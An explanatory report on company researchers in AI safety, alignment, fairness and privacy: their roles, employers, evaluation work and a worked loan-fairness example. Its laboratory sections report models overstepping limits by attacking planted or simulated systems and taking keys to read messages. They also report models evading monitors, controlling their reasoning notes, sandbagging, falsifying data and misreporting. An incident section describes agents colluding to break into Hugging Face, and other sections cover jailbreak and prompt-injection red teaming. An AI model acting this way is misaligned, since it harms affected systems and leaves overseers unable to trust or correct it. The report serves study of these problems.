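# Technical researchers on AI safety, alignment, fairness, explainability and privacy in companies: their work, their research agendas and their dealings with product teams, lawyers and executives

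## Who are these researchers, and where do they work?

Companies that build or sell artificial intelligence employ scientists and engineers to find, measure and reduce the harm their systems can do. Some work at frontier laboratories, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which train the most capable general-purpose models. They usually call their field AI safety or alignment. Others work at technology companies, banks, hospitals and other organisations that put AI into products or decisions, where the usual name is responsible AI. Unlike their colleagues in law and policy, all these researchers write code, run experiments on models and analyse the results.

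The occupation is young. *Mapping the Responsible AI Profession* (2025), a report by techUK, the trade body for British technology companies, compares it to privacy work twenty years ago, when people moved into the field from other jobs and there was no regular career path.

### The five fields

Fairness researchers look for cases where a system treats some groups worse than others without good reason, and try to find the cause in the data or the model. A typical problem is a recruitment tool that ranks women below men with the same record.

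Explainability researchers develop methods that give people reasons for a model's output. These methods can help when, for example, a bank's model turns down a loan and nobody at the branch can tell the applicant why, or what to change before applying again. Interpretability is a related field that studies a model's inner workings, and it mostly serves researchers rather than people like the loan applicant.

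Privacy researchers study what personal information a system takes in, keeps and can reveal, and try to limit all three. For example, a writing assistant trained on a company's emails might complete one employee's sentence with another's home address.

Technical AI safety is research and engineering meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, error or unintended behaviour. For example, a chatbot might give a parent the wrong dose for a child's medicine.

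Alignment is the part of safety concerned with making a model pursue what its developers and users intend. If a developer trains an assistant to earn high ratings from users, and users rate praise highly, the assistant may praise a business plan that will cost its owner her savings, even though neither the developer nor the owner wants that.

The field is loosely defined, and so are its terms. The practitioners Rismani and Moon (2023) interviewed for *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner* often described themselves as translators, because a term like "fairness" or "transparency" means one thing to a statistician and another to a lawyer.

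### Why safety and responsible AI grew up apart

Most people in these fields come out of one of two research communities with little shared history. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the safety community to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a machine far more capable than people might escape human control and end in catastrophe. In 2016 a paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned that fear into engineering problems. It listed five:

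- damage that a system does as a by-product of reaching its goal;
- "reward hacking", where a system scores well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring;
- supervision of work that people cannot check in full ("scalable oversight");
- learning by trial and error without dangerous trials;
- reliable behaviour in conditions unlike the training data.

Effective altruism, a movement that treats the prevention of human extinction as a moral priority, had a strong influence on the field's direction.

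The ethics community, which gave rise to much of responsible AI, grew out of critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of technology. Its members started with harms that were already happening and that affected some people more than others. Their usual label is FATE, short for fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics.

Safety and ethics researchers can diagnose the same faulty recruitment tool differently. Someone trained in safety will tend to see an objective that the developers specified badly, while someone trained in ethics will tend to see a tool that repeats past discrimination at scale, and will want to know who chose the objective. Roytburg and Miller summarise this as the difference between alignment as control and alignment as justice. The two groups also use different terms for overlapping problems. What safety researchers call "interpretability" is close to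 what ethics researchers call "transparency", and "scalable oversight" is close to "accountability".

There is also some ill feeling. Critics of the safety community say talk of distant catastrophe draws money and attention away from people AI is harming now. Critics of the ethics community reply that an engineer cannot tell from a call for "justice" what to change in a model.

Ethics researchers have their own conferences, chiefly the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). Safety researchers more often publish at general machine-learning conferences or release preprints and company posts.

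To measure the gap, Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics, and mapped who had written with whom. By their measure, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between two people on the same side. The gap is real but less clear-cut than that figure makes it look, because 51 per cent of the 4,564 authors in the network, all with at least two papers, had matched keywords from both lists and counted as "mixed".

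Roytburg and Miller also emphasise that a few authors connect the two camps, with the best-connected 1 per cent lying on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between them. But when the researchers shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9 per cent. Most of that concentration therefore comes from a general pattern in co-authorship, in which a few people write with many others, rather than from anything particular to safety and ethics.

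### Research, applied work and assurance

Job titles are a poor guide to what people in these fields do, because "researcher" can cover three kinds of work that produce different things.

One person does research, inventing and publishing a way to measure bias when the company does not know its applicants' sex or ethnicity. This produces new knowledge whose value does not depend on any single product. A colleague does applied work, using a known method to retrain this particular tool until the gap between men and women closes. This work succeeds if the tool improves. Someone else does assurance, running a fixed set of tests on the finished tool and reporting the results and known faults in writing to whoever decides whether it goes on sale. Good assurance may leave the product unchanged, since its purpose is to inform that decision.

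In practice one person often does two of these jobs, or all of them. This saves money, but the person who made the repair may also be the one who tests it, and has an obvious reason to find it sound. techUK wants companies to draw clear boundaries between ethics, audit and compliance roles, because ethics work can otherwise be reduced to ticking off a regulator's list.

Rismani and Moon derived seven AI ethics occupations from job postings and interviews. They searched LinkedIn, Indeed and SimplyHired every two months from March 2020 to March 2022, added postings from specialist mailing lists, and kept 79 that described putting AI ethics into practice in industry, including non-profit organisations. They also interviewed 14 people who held such jobs, for 45 to 60 minutes each.

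| Occupation | Postings | Interviews | Main duties | Skills employers wanted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Researcher (technical) | 24 | 2 | Run a research agenda, devise solutions, report findings inside and outside the company | Programming, analysis, clear writing and speaking; usually a PhD |
| Researcher (law, philosophy, social science) | 14 | 3 | Study policy and social effects, carry out impact assessments, link research, product and legal teams | Qualitative and quantitative methods, some programming, facilitation |
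| Data scientist | 10 | 0 | Prepare data; build models and test them for fairness and transparency | Python, R and SQL, auditing methods, familiarity with regulation |
| Engineer | 8 | 0 | Build shared tools and workflows that test for bias, explainability, safety and alignment | Software development, machine learning, system safety |
| Manager | 7 | 5 | Bring responsible-AI practice into a product, or start a company programme | Business sense, setting priorities, persuasion |
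| Policy analyst | 4 | 1 | Interpret and apply policy, deal with regulators | Knowledge of law and precedent, familiarity with AI |
| Director | 4 | 2 | Set strategy and build capacity across the company | Leadership, building relationships, technical and policy knowledge |

A few postings fitted none of these categories. One was for a "safety specialist", who would use systems built on language models and find where they failed. Such jobs were rare at the time but have since become familiar at the laboratories.

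Technical researchers were the largest group, and their job postings covered fairness, explainability, safety, alignment, privacy and auditability. Unlike university researchers, they had to set research directions that supported the company's needs, and employers stressed communication with product, legal and executive teams. Most employers wanted a doctorate in computer science or a related field, though one research manager told Rismani and Moon that a PhD in computer science was not essential and that experience leading a research agenda mattered more. The engineers' duties were closer to applied work. Data scientists' duties were the closest to assurance, because in addition to modelling they had to read regulations and standards and test whether systems met them.

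Job postings did not quite match the backgrounds of the people doing the work. Few postings for managers mentioned a degree, and those that did mainly named a technical field such as computer science. Yet most of the managers whom Rismani and Moon interviewed had finished their studies in subjects such as philosophy, media studies or policy, and had taught themselves the rest. More generally, employers listed skills from many disciplines, while the people in these jobs had usually specialised in one or two and learned to work across the others. Interviewees said it was "very difficult" to recruit the second group of researchers in the table, who need to combine law, methods and a working knowledge of AI.

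The study covers only English-language material from companies in North America and Europe, and Rismani and Moon finished collecting it before ChatGPT came out. Their search terms included phrases such as "AI ethics lead" and "fairness researcher", but not "safety" or "alignment". The mailing lists will have made up for some of this, but the sample probably leans towards ethics over safety. Rismani and Moon added the interviews because a job posting doesn't prove that anybody took the job or that it turned out as described.

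### Four kinds of employer

Researchers at a frontier laboratory work on the model itself. They can look inside it, change its training, and test it before anyone outside has access. Each flaw also matters more, because it reaches every company that builds on the model.

A large technology company may train such models as well (Google owns DeepMind), but much of its responsible-AI work concerns a long list of products, including search, advertising, photo software and translation. Researchers there deal with many product teams and have to find tests that serve more than one of them. Rismani and Moon note that often only large technology companies can afford dedicated staff, although even there, interviewees who do this research complain of thin resources.

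In banks and insurers, regulation shapes the work more than anything else. Their models are often modest by a laboratory's standards, but they determine whether a person gets a mortgage. According to techUK, financial firms concentrate on reducing bias and on model governance, meaning the rules on who approves, monitors and withdraws a model. British law pushes them to do this through the consumer duty, which obliges firms to act in their customers' interest. Healthcare organisations put patient safety and privacy first. A regulated firm may also have bought its model from another company, in which case its staff can test the model's outputs but can do much less about how it was built.

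A start-up seldom has a department for this work. An engineer or founder may spend part of the week on it, or a consultant may come in when a customer demands an assessment. Rismani and Moon's interviewees had to answer questions such as "what is the value of considering AI ethics in a start-up?" In smaller organisations more broadly, techUK found hybrid posts, with AI oversight added to an existing technical or governance job. Much of this work has gone to privacy staff. techUK cites a report from their professional association, the IAPP, in which 69 per cent of data protection professionals had taken on AI oversight.

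### Where a company puts them

A company that does hire such people has to decide where they sit. There are three basic arrangements.

A company can put these researchers in a separate team with its own manager and agenda. They then have colleagues who understand their work, and they do not report to the people whose product they are testing. techUK adds that a team has more influence in a company than isolated individuals do, and that its members can share the emotional strain. But a team outside the product may learn of a design decision when it is already hard to change. A separate team is also easy to close. OpenAI announced its "Superalignment" team in 2023, promised it a fifth of the company's computing power, and dissolved it within a year.

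A company can instead embed its researchers, so that a fairness researcher joins the team that builds the recruitment tool and an alignment researcher joins the group that trains the model. They see problems early and can often fix them immediately. But they share that team's deadlines, and usually its manager, so they risk more by reporting an unwelcome finding.

The third arrangement combines the two. A central team sets methods and standards, and some of its members work inside product or model teams while still reporting to the central team. techUK reports that many organisations are moving towards something similar, which it calls "hub and spoke". In its version, the people at the spokes may be existing experts in law, risk or engineering whom the central team coordinates but who don't belong to it. Using existing experts costs less but ties them less closely to the central team.

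Whom these staff report to matters as much as where they sit. Early responsible-AI staff often worked in human resources or in the department for environmental and social reporting. techUK finds that they now more commonly report to a chief technology officer, a chief data officer or a head of AI governance. Those with direct access to senior leaders say they get more done, though they are judging their own success.

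These arrangements also make the researchers hard to count, and there seems to be no sound public figure for how many people do technical safety work in companies. The closest is an estimate that Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, published in March 2026 in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson 2026). She had asked the laboratories for numbers and got none, so she turned to Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Mint's reprint of the column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, gives the estimate as 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI together, a little over 3 per cent of their more than 11,000 employees.

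The number could be too high or too low. Glass.ai included fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, who are normally outsiders paid for each flaw they report. It also counted work on security and on protecting users' mental health along with alignment, so it did not isolate technical safety research. But a search of public profiles misses anyone who does not advertise the work, and a laboratory employee whose title is "member of technical staff" may be working on almost anything. The estimate also covers only those four companies.

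OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the figure was too low. Anthropic, for which Glass.ai had found 119 people, said that safety was "not siloed into one function" but ran through all its key teams. If so, a count based on job titles will miss many people who work on safety. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing its own number, but all three companies declined to publish theirs.

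## What does a safety or alignment researcher do at an AI laboratory?

Much of the work follows the schedule of model releases. A laboratory trains a new model on a vast amount of text, shapes how it behaves towards users in a further stage called post-training, and then puts it on sale. Safety researchers have work to do at every stage. The fullest public record of that work is the system card, the report on tests, risks and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) accompanied the model's release on 3 September, and Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) appeared on 22 September.

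The steps overlap. Researchers test a model while colleagues are still training it, and what they find can change the training.

### Naming the dangers

Researchers first decide what to test for. They start with the company's safety framework, its written policy on which capabilities require which safeguards, and add what they have learned from earlier models and incidents. They then turn a broad fear into a question that an experiment can answer and pass it to the people who build the tests.

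*Path to Astra* explains that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model counts as "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. One is to find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The other is to take a broad goal and plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach this level. Because the framework requires safeguards for such a model even before release, OpenAI encrypted Astra's files, restricted access to them, and paused any internal work that did not meet the new rules.

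Anthropic distinguishes help with known biological and chemical weapons, which it labels CB-1, from help with new ones, which it labels CB-2. It put Opus 5.5 at CB-1. The model still had several of the weaknesses that had led Anthropic to rule out CB-2 for an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks these weaknesses limit how far Opus 5.5 could replace scarce human experts.

Other dangers are harder to measure. Anthropic also tracks whether AI is speeding up the company's research, and it found no sustained doubling of the pace that it could attribute to AI. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, asked in its outside assessment whether Opus 5.5 would now speed up Anthropic's research dramatically, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was building the model. No single test can answer either question. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI,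 complained in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), his review of an earlier model's card, that Anthropic's tests could no longer rule out the next danger level in this area and that the company had relied on a survey of its employees instead.

### Building and running the tests

A researcher who builds evaluations receives a version of the model, often unfinished, and a question from the list of dangers. They construct a situation in which the fault would appear, run it hundreds or thousands of times, and report the failure rate along with the reasons to doubt it. Some tests require a version that customers will never get. To learn how well Opus 5.5 could run a covert influence campaign, Anthropic used a variant with reduced safety training, because testers can't measure how well a model could do a job it refuses to do.

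OpenAI also requires a new version of a model to pass certain alignment tests before employees can use it.

One of the Astra tests uses ExploitGym, an academic set of hacking exercises in which a model has to break into an assigned target and retrieve a hidden string of text, the "flag". OpenAI's researchers took the hardest exercises, some of them perhaps impossible, and planted a second flag as a trap in a system outside the target, where it took real effort to reach. A well-aligned model should leave that system alone however often its legitimate attempts fail. The table compares Astra's results on this test and three others from the card with those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

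| Fault OpenAI tested for | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacking the planted system | 55.4% | 0% |
| Looking for a way round an access error or content restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Trying to get round a second model's refusal to allow an action | 5% | 0% |
| Causing an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised payment, in workplace software | 18.8% | 3.4% |

Astra retrieved the legitimate flag in only 1.3 per cent of its runs on the trap, so in nearly all of them it failed without cheating. The first three rows show the models at their highest reasoning effort. Such figures vary with the settings, and OpenAI's launch announcement gives Sol's rate on the trap as 48 per cent. OpenAI also warns that the trap covers two planted services in unusually difficult exercises, and that a zero on it does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere.

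Traps show what a model does in invented situations. To estimate what Astra would do in ordinary work, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models. Researchers kept each conversation unchanged up to the last turn, had Astra and Sol each produce a new ending, and used another language model to simulate the software tools they called. A monitoring model graded each ending for misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, and Sol received 73. In one of Astra's flagged cases, a user had asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

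A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but some of the improvement may be in what Astra writes down rather than in what it does. The monitor judged each model by its chain of thought, the notes a reasoning model writes before it acts or answers. In other tests, OpenAI found that Astra puts less incriminating material in those notes than Sol does.

Much of the work is checking whether test results show what they appear to show. In one test, two models, Astra and Sol, both smuggled confidential figures out of a document, and a monitor that could see only their actions caught Astra more often. When the researchers examined what the models had done, they found that Astra had hidden the figures more conspicuously than Sol, and they concluded that its intent to conceal was no weaker. In another case, researchers reviewed a set of apparent failures by hand and found that in most of them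 the monitor and the grader had disagreed about what counted. Some errors are found only after publication. On 22 September OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a set of health questions because it had configured the original test wrongly.

### Red teaming

Red-teamers try to make a system misbehave so that the company finds its faults before release. Some of their attacks are jailbreaks, in which a user words a request to get help that the model should refuse. Others are prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email that the model will read while working for someone else. The red team passes the attacks that worked to colleagues, who can train the model against them. OpenAI also reruns jailbreaks from earlier rounds on each new model to see whether they still work.

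Researchers now use models to do much of the attacking. OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red to test and train its models. A model trained against one attacker may learn to resist only that attacker's methods, so OpenAI took half the prompts in its fixed set of jailbreaks from an attacker that had supplied no training data.

The results of prompt-injection tests depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. In OpenAI's own test, Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of prompt injections. Gray Swan, a company that makes automated red-teaming tools, ran 1,810 selected attacks and estimated that an attacker would succeed within 15 attempts in 8.5 per cent of scenarios for Astra and 27.0 per cent for Sol. The two tests used different attacks, so they are not strictly comparable, but Gray Swan's estimate accounts for the repeated attempts that a real attacker can usually make.

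Outside testers can also investigate questions that a company's own staff did not. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked simulated open-source software projects outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out using it more explicitly.

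OpenAI's trap and AISI's simulation both test whether a model given a hard hacking task will attack something it was not asked to attack. OpenAI's trap recorded no such attacks, but in AISI's simulation Astra made them in about one run in eight when the instructions did not mention the internet. AISI cautions that Astra's notes often raised the possibility that the environment was a simulation. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly worked that out, the result is a much weaker guide to its behavior in the real world. AISI was still running experiments on this when OpenAI published the card.

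Outside evaluators also work under tight limits. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, had three days to test a nearly finished version of Astra. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra's notes showed awareness of being tested in 50.6 per cent of samples. Because of this awareness and the short testing time, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

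### Changing behaviour in post-training

When a test reveals a fault in a model, some researchers work on removing it. They start with the failures and the company's description of how the model should behave, which at OpenAI is called the Model Spec. They then prepare examples for the model to learn from, and grading rules that reward or penalise it as it practises tasks. The new version goes back to the testers.

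OpenAI trained Astra on a large and varied set of examples of how the Model Spec's principles apply. In the same stage, it taught the model how to respond to signs of mental-health trouble, recognise prompt injections and follow stricter rules for users under 18. It also penalised cheating and unauthorised actions wherever they appeared in training tasks.

Researchers have to keep test material out of the training. If a model was trained on a test, a good score may show only that it memorised the answers. OpenAI built the tests in the second and third rows of the table after it had finished training Astra, and it states that it made no training exercises to match the trap. A good score on those tests is therefore some evidence that what Astra learned carries over to new situations.

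The training can also make a model refuse too much or too little. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 on coding and computer tasks without the extra safeguards it applies in production. The model helped with harmless and dual-use security work more often than any other model in the comparison, but refused malicious requests least often. A researcher who makes it refuse more malicious requests risks making it refuse more harmless and dual-use work too. Anthropic has set the classifiers around Opus 5.5, separate programs that block dangerous exchanges, to err on the side of blocking while it works to reduce false alarms.

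Sometimes a written instruction improves a model's behaviour as much as training does. When OpenAI gave Sol a policy on when to stop and ask the user for approval, Sol's rate of unintended outcomes in workplace software fell from 18.8 to 8.0 per cent. The same policy lowered Astra's rate only from 3.4 to 3.0 per cent.

### Auditing the model for hidden aims

A model could do well on all these tests and still have aims that nobody intended. Alignment researchers who audit a model therefore look for signs that it behaves well only when watched, and for faults that nobody thought to test for.

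Anthropic's main tool for this is its automated behavioural audit. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a third-party digest of the method, people write about 1,150 scenarios, which an "investigator" model uses to conduct 2,300 sessions with the model under test. The investigator can play the user, invent the results of software tools, and rewind a conversation to try another approach. A separate "judge" model then scores the behaviour on roughly 30 dimensions, such as honesty and safety. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 achieved the best scores of any model so far.

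The audit is one part of a larger assessment. In one Anthropic system card, the assessment also includes reports from staff who tried the model early, monitoring of the model's use inside the company, a review of its training data, and a review by Claude itself.

The biggest difficulty is that models increasingly recognise tests. OpenAI has another model check Astra's notes for "metagaming", or reasoning about how Astra will be graded, rewarded or monitored. The narrower term "oversight gaming" covers cases where Astra acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result. OpenAI suggests treating evaluations with a lot of metagaming much like those a model has already seen in training.

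Besides the written notes, Anthropic uses interpretability tools, which read the model's internal state. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, collects the results. In 36 per cent of audit transcripts for Opus 5.5, the tools linked the model's internal recognition that it was being tested to a concrete choice it made. For a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, the figure was 43 per cent. cheema complains that in the Mythos card Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes behaviour, or even in which direction.

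That complaint seems fair, because a record audit score is hard to interpret without such an estimate. OpenAI attempted one in its replay of employees' coding tasks. Astra's notes showed awareness of a test in 9.6 per cent of those runs and Sol's in 2.8 per cent. When the researchers excluded every task where either model had shown awareness, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer level-3 flags than Sol, close to the 53 per cent in the full comparison. This method can detect only awareness that a model writes down.

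Auditors provide an argument as well as scores. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes its case on misalignment through numbered claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from known faults is low, and that severe unknown faults affecting all of a model's behaviour are very unlikely. The report also lists ways the case could fail, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic kept its overall judgement that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low.

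### Monitoring the model in use

Researchers also build systems that monitor what a model does. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's use of software tools inside the company, including during training, and at launch it extended similar monitoring to customers' use. A monitoring model reads Astra's notes and actions and assigns each problem a priority, and the system pages the security team for problems with the highest priority.

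Researchers test the monitor by having the model attempt sabotage. They take unfinished coding sessions from OpenAI employees, rebuild the relevant company systems in isolation, and instruct the model to finish the coding job while secretly doing damage, such as switching off monitoring. They then delete the sabotage instruction from the record and check whether the monitor notices the sabotage. A sensitive monitor with access to the whole record missed almost nothing. The system OpenAI uses was less reliable, and Astra sometimes avoided triggering an alert with high enough priority to page someone.

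The results on the notes themselves are more worrying. Astra's notes tend to be shorter than Sol's and more often leave out the evidence a monitor needs. Astra also has far more control over its notes. Researchers asked models to follow arbitrary rules in them, such as using only lower-case letters. Among notes of 750 to 1,250 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), Astra complied in 60.9 per cent of cases, Sol in 16.1 per cent and the older GPT-5.5 in 1.7 per cent. A model with that much control might also be able to keep evidence of misbehaviour out of its notes. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide necessary reasoning inside innocent-looking text. The company does not yet know why the control increased, though it is fairly confident that it did not directly reward or penalise the notes in training.

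OpenAI released Astra anyway. The company argues that the model's alignment is the main protection and that monitoring is an additional layer. But researchers learned much of what they know about Astra's alignment by reading its notes, so the two layers are less independent than they sound. Transformer, an AI news site, quotes a further admission from the card that OpenAI would probably not catch Astra if it secretly and deliberately did badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, told readers he was "very worried" that Astra was already doing this on safety tasks.

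### Writing the system card

The system card collects these results. OpenAI's card begins with an overview of the main risks, then covers training data, use inside the company, harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injection, health, factual errors, alignment, outside tests and monitoring. Anthropic organises the opening summary for Opus 5.5 around its safety policy, with sections on cybersecurity, harmful requests and the model's behaviour as an agent.

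Both companies publish under the company's name, so readers usually cannot tell which researcher wrote what. Mowshowitz describes some of the internal process in his account of Opus 4.6. One Anthropic team tested for specific capabilities, a second team criticised its findings, and the results went to the Responsible Scaling Officer and then to the chief executive, who made the decision.

Outside testers do not have full control over their sections either. METR had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days, under an unpaid agreement, and used five tasks to test its capabilities. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final wording. In June, METR (2026) had tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post before METR could publish it. METR usefully discloses these terms at the top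 of each text, but readers still can't see what the companies changed.

A card can change after release. On 9 September, six days after Astra's launch, OpenAI revised the alignment section to explain which tests it had built after training and to emphasize their limits more. It also removed a chart comparing models on metagaming because it thought the chart was confusing. The caution about the zero result in the trap is very important for interpreting that result, and judging by the change log, OpenAI seems not to have made it clearly enough at launch.

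### Investigating incidents

When a model does real damage, researchers have to reconstruct what happened from the records. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Four days later, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

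OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned, published reports on 26 August. In its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main aim was to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

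The remedy depends partly on why the agents attacked another company. Stronger barriers would have helped in any case, and OpenAI did tighten the isolation of its models. But if the agents attacked because they were preoccupied with their score, the training that made them so needs attention too.

The investigation also led to new tests. OpenAI built the trap with the planted flag and examined the models' notes for signs that they were looking for other agents. It found such signs in 43 per cent of a sample of Sol's runs and in under 4 per cent of Astra's. In another test, the researchers left a message board with improper instructions where a browsing agent would find it. Sol followed the instructions in 52 per cent of runs and Astra in none. Anthropic, which had had incidents of its own, also added scenarios modelled on real incidents to its tests of Opus 5.5.

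Training a model against the behaviour seen in an incident can remove that behaviour but leave its cause in place, which may make the next sign of trouble harder to spot. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* therefore asks assessors to examine a developer's internal incidents and whether training may be suppressing evidence of something worse. OpenAI's statement that it did not train Astra on copies of the trap addresses part of that concern, but the company's general penalties for cheating could still have taught the model to avoid whatever looks like cheating to a grader.

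### Research that serves no single release

Some researchers work on questions that are not tied to a product launch. One study described on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog found that "AI organizations", teams of AI agents with a common goal, produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents. Another project developed a way to search for categories of user requests that reliably bring out flaws in a model's character, whereas an ordinary red-teamer would look for individual prompts.

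Companies often use work of this kind later, when they release a model. To measure how much a monitor could learn from Astra's notes, OpenAI used a set of tests that Guan and colleagues had published in 2025. The figures on Astra's control of its notes come from CoT-Control, a research suite of more than 13,000 tasks. Part of the value of both is that they weren't made for Astra, so researchers can run the same tests on successive models and see a trend. Without them, OpenAI would have known much less about how quickly its monitoring was becoming less effective.

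Other projects prepare for a future in which people have to supervise models more capable than themselves. In "weak-to-strong" research, scientists simulate this by trying to train a strong model using only the supervision of a weaker one. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to AI agents, which proposed ideas, ran experiments and tried again. The team reported that the agents outperformed human researchers. The team tried this because they had far more promising research directions than people to pursue them.

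### Automated alignment researchers

In August 2026 Anthropic published a broader experiment in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The researchers gave Claude ten alignment failures to reduce, one at a time, including deception, privacy violations and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each failure, Claude searched the literature, proposed a training method and data, trained a model, tested it and repeated the process.

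The researchers measured success by how much of the "safety gap" a method closed. The gap was the difference between the model's original score and a perfect score on public benchmarks. They rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities, and they did not let Claude pass on its own alignment by having the other model learn directly from it. A monitoring agent read each proposed method before it ran.

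Claude found improvements for all ten failures and closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap. Its best methods also worked on benchmarks it had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger than those it had experimented on.

Twenty-eight human safety researchers also proposed methods, with up to eight hours each. On deception, six of them closed an average of 20 per cent of the gap, against 85 per cent for Claude. Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not revise their proposals after seeing the results. Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run. The difference between the best entries was also smaller than the averages suggest, with Claude's best method doing 20 per cent better than the best human proposal. Anthropic thinks Claude could identify promising methods for people to refine.

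The team then ran a test closer to production. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to correct an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its usual alignment training. It tried over 50 solutions and closed 65 per cent of the gap, while the released Opus 4.8 had closed 72 per cent. The best method used just over 2,000 training examples, and Anthropic calls it roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure. That comparison favours the automated method, because the normal procedure has to deal with many problems the benchmarks leave out. Anthropic acknowledges that the failures in the study were narrower than those in production, and that it did not test whether the gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

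The experiment suggests that researchers would spend less time devising and tuning fixes for faults that can already be measured. Claude had benchmarks to work with because people had noticed deception and sycophancy, argued about what they were and found ways to score them. It could not work this way on a failure so rare or so new that no benchmark exists. People would also have to check the automated researcher's work. A monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts, and Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most attempts because the model still tends to reveal them in its reasoning. Astra's results suggest that researchers cannot rely on these disclosures for long.

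They would also need to know whether a model does safety research honestly and as well as it can. AISI tested Astra as an assistant in a simulated AI company and found no unprompted sabotage and very few refusals. Apollo gave Astra a simulated study of AI welfare, in which it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. Sol had done so in 36 of 100 runs. In answer to some follow-up questions, Astra repeated false claims to a human or withheld corrections to what it had falsified.

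## What do fairness and explainability researchers do in a company?

Most of these researchers work on models far smaller than those of frontier AI laboratories. A typical model scores loan applications, ranks job candidates or flags malicious reviews, and outputs a number or a category.

### A loan model and two groups

Suppose a bank has 1,000 loan applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B, and a model sorts them into three bands. In both groups, 90 per cent of people in the high band would repay a loan, compared with 50 per cent in the middle band and 10 per cent in the low band. Group A has 800 people in the high band, 150 in the middle and 50 in the low, so 800 of its members would repay. Group B has 400, 200 and 400, so 500 of its members would repay.

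The bank starts by lending to everyone in the high band and nobody else. A fairness researcher would probably begin with the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants who get a loan. It is 80 per cent for group A and 40 per cent for group B. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 0.5, a ratio that fairness software usually calls "disparate impact".

The researcher would also look at the true-positive rate, which is the share of good borrowers (those who would repay a loan) who get one. In group A, 720 of the 800 good borrowers (90 per cent) get a loan. In group B, 360 of the 500 (72 per cent) do. A model satisfies "equal opportunity" when these two rates match.

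Group B does worse on both measures, although the bank applied the same rule to everyone. The bank can close either gap by lending to more of group B. To raise group B's true-positive rate to 90 per cent, it also has to approve 180 of the 200 people in group B's middle band, assuming it picks them at random. To make the selection rates equal, it has to approve all of group B's middle band and half of its low band.

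| Lending rule | Selection rates (A, B) | Ratio | True-positive rates (A, B) | Group B loans that go bad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same cut-off for everyone | 80%, 40% | 0.50 | 90%, 72% | 40 of 400 |
| Equal true-positive rates | 80%, 58% | 0.725 | 90%, 90% | 130 of 580 |
| Equal selection rates | 80%, 80% | 1.00 | 90%, 96% | 320 of 800 |

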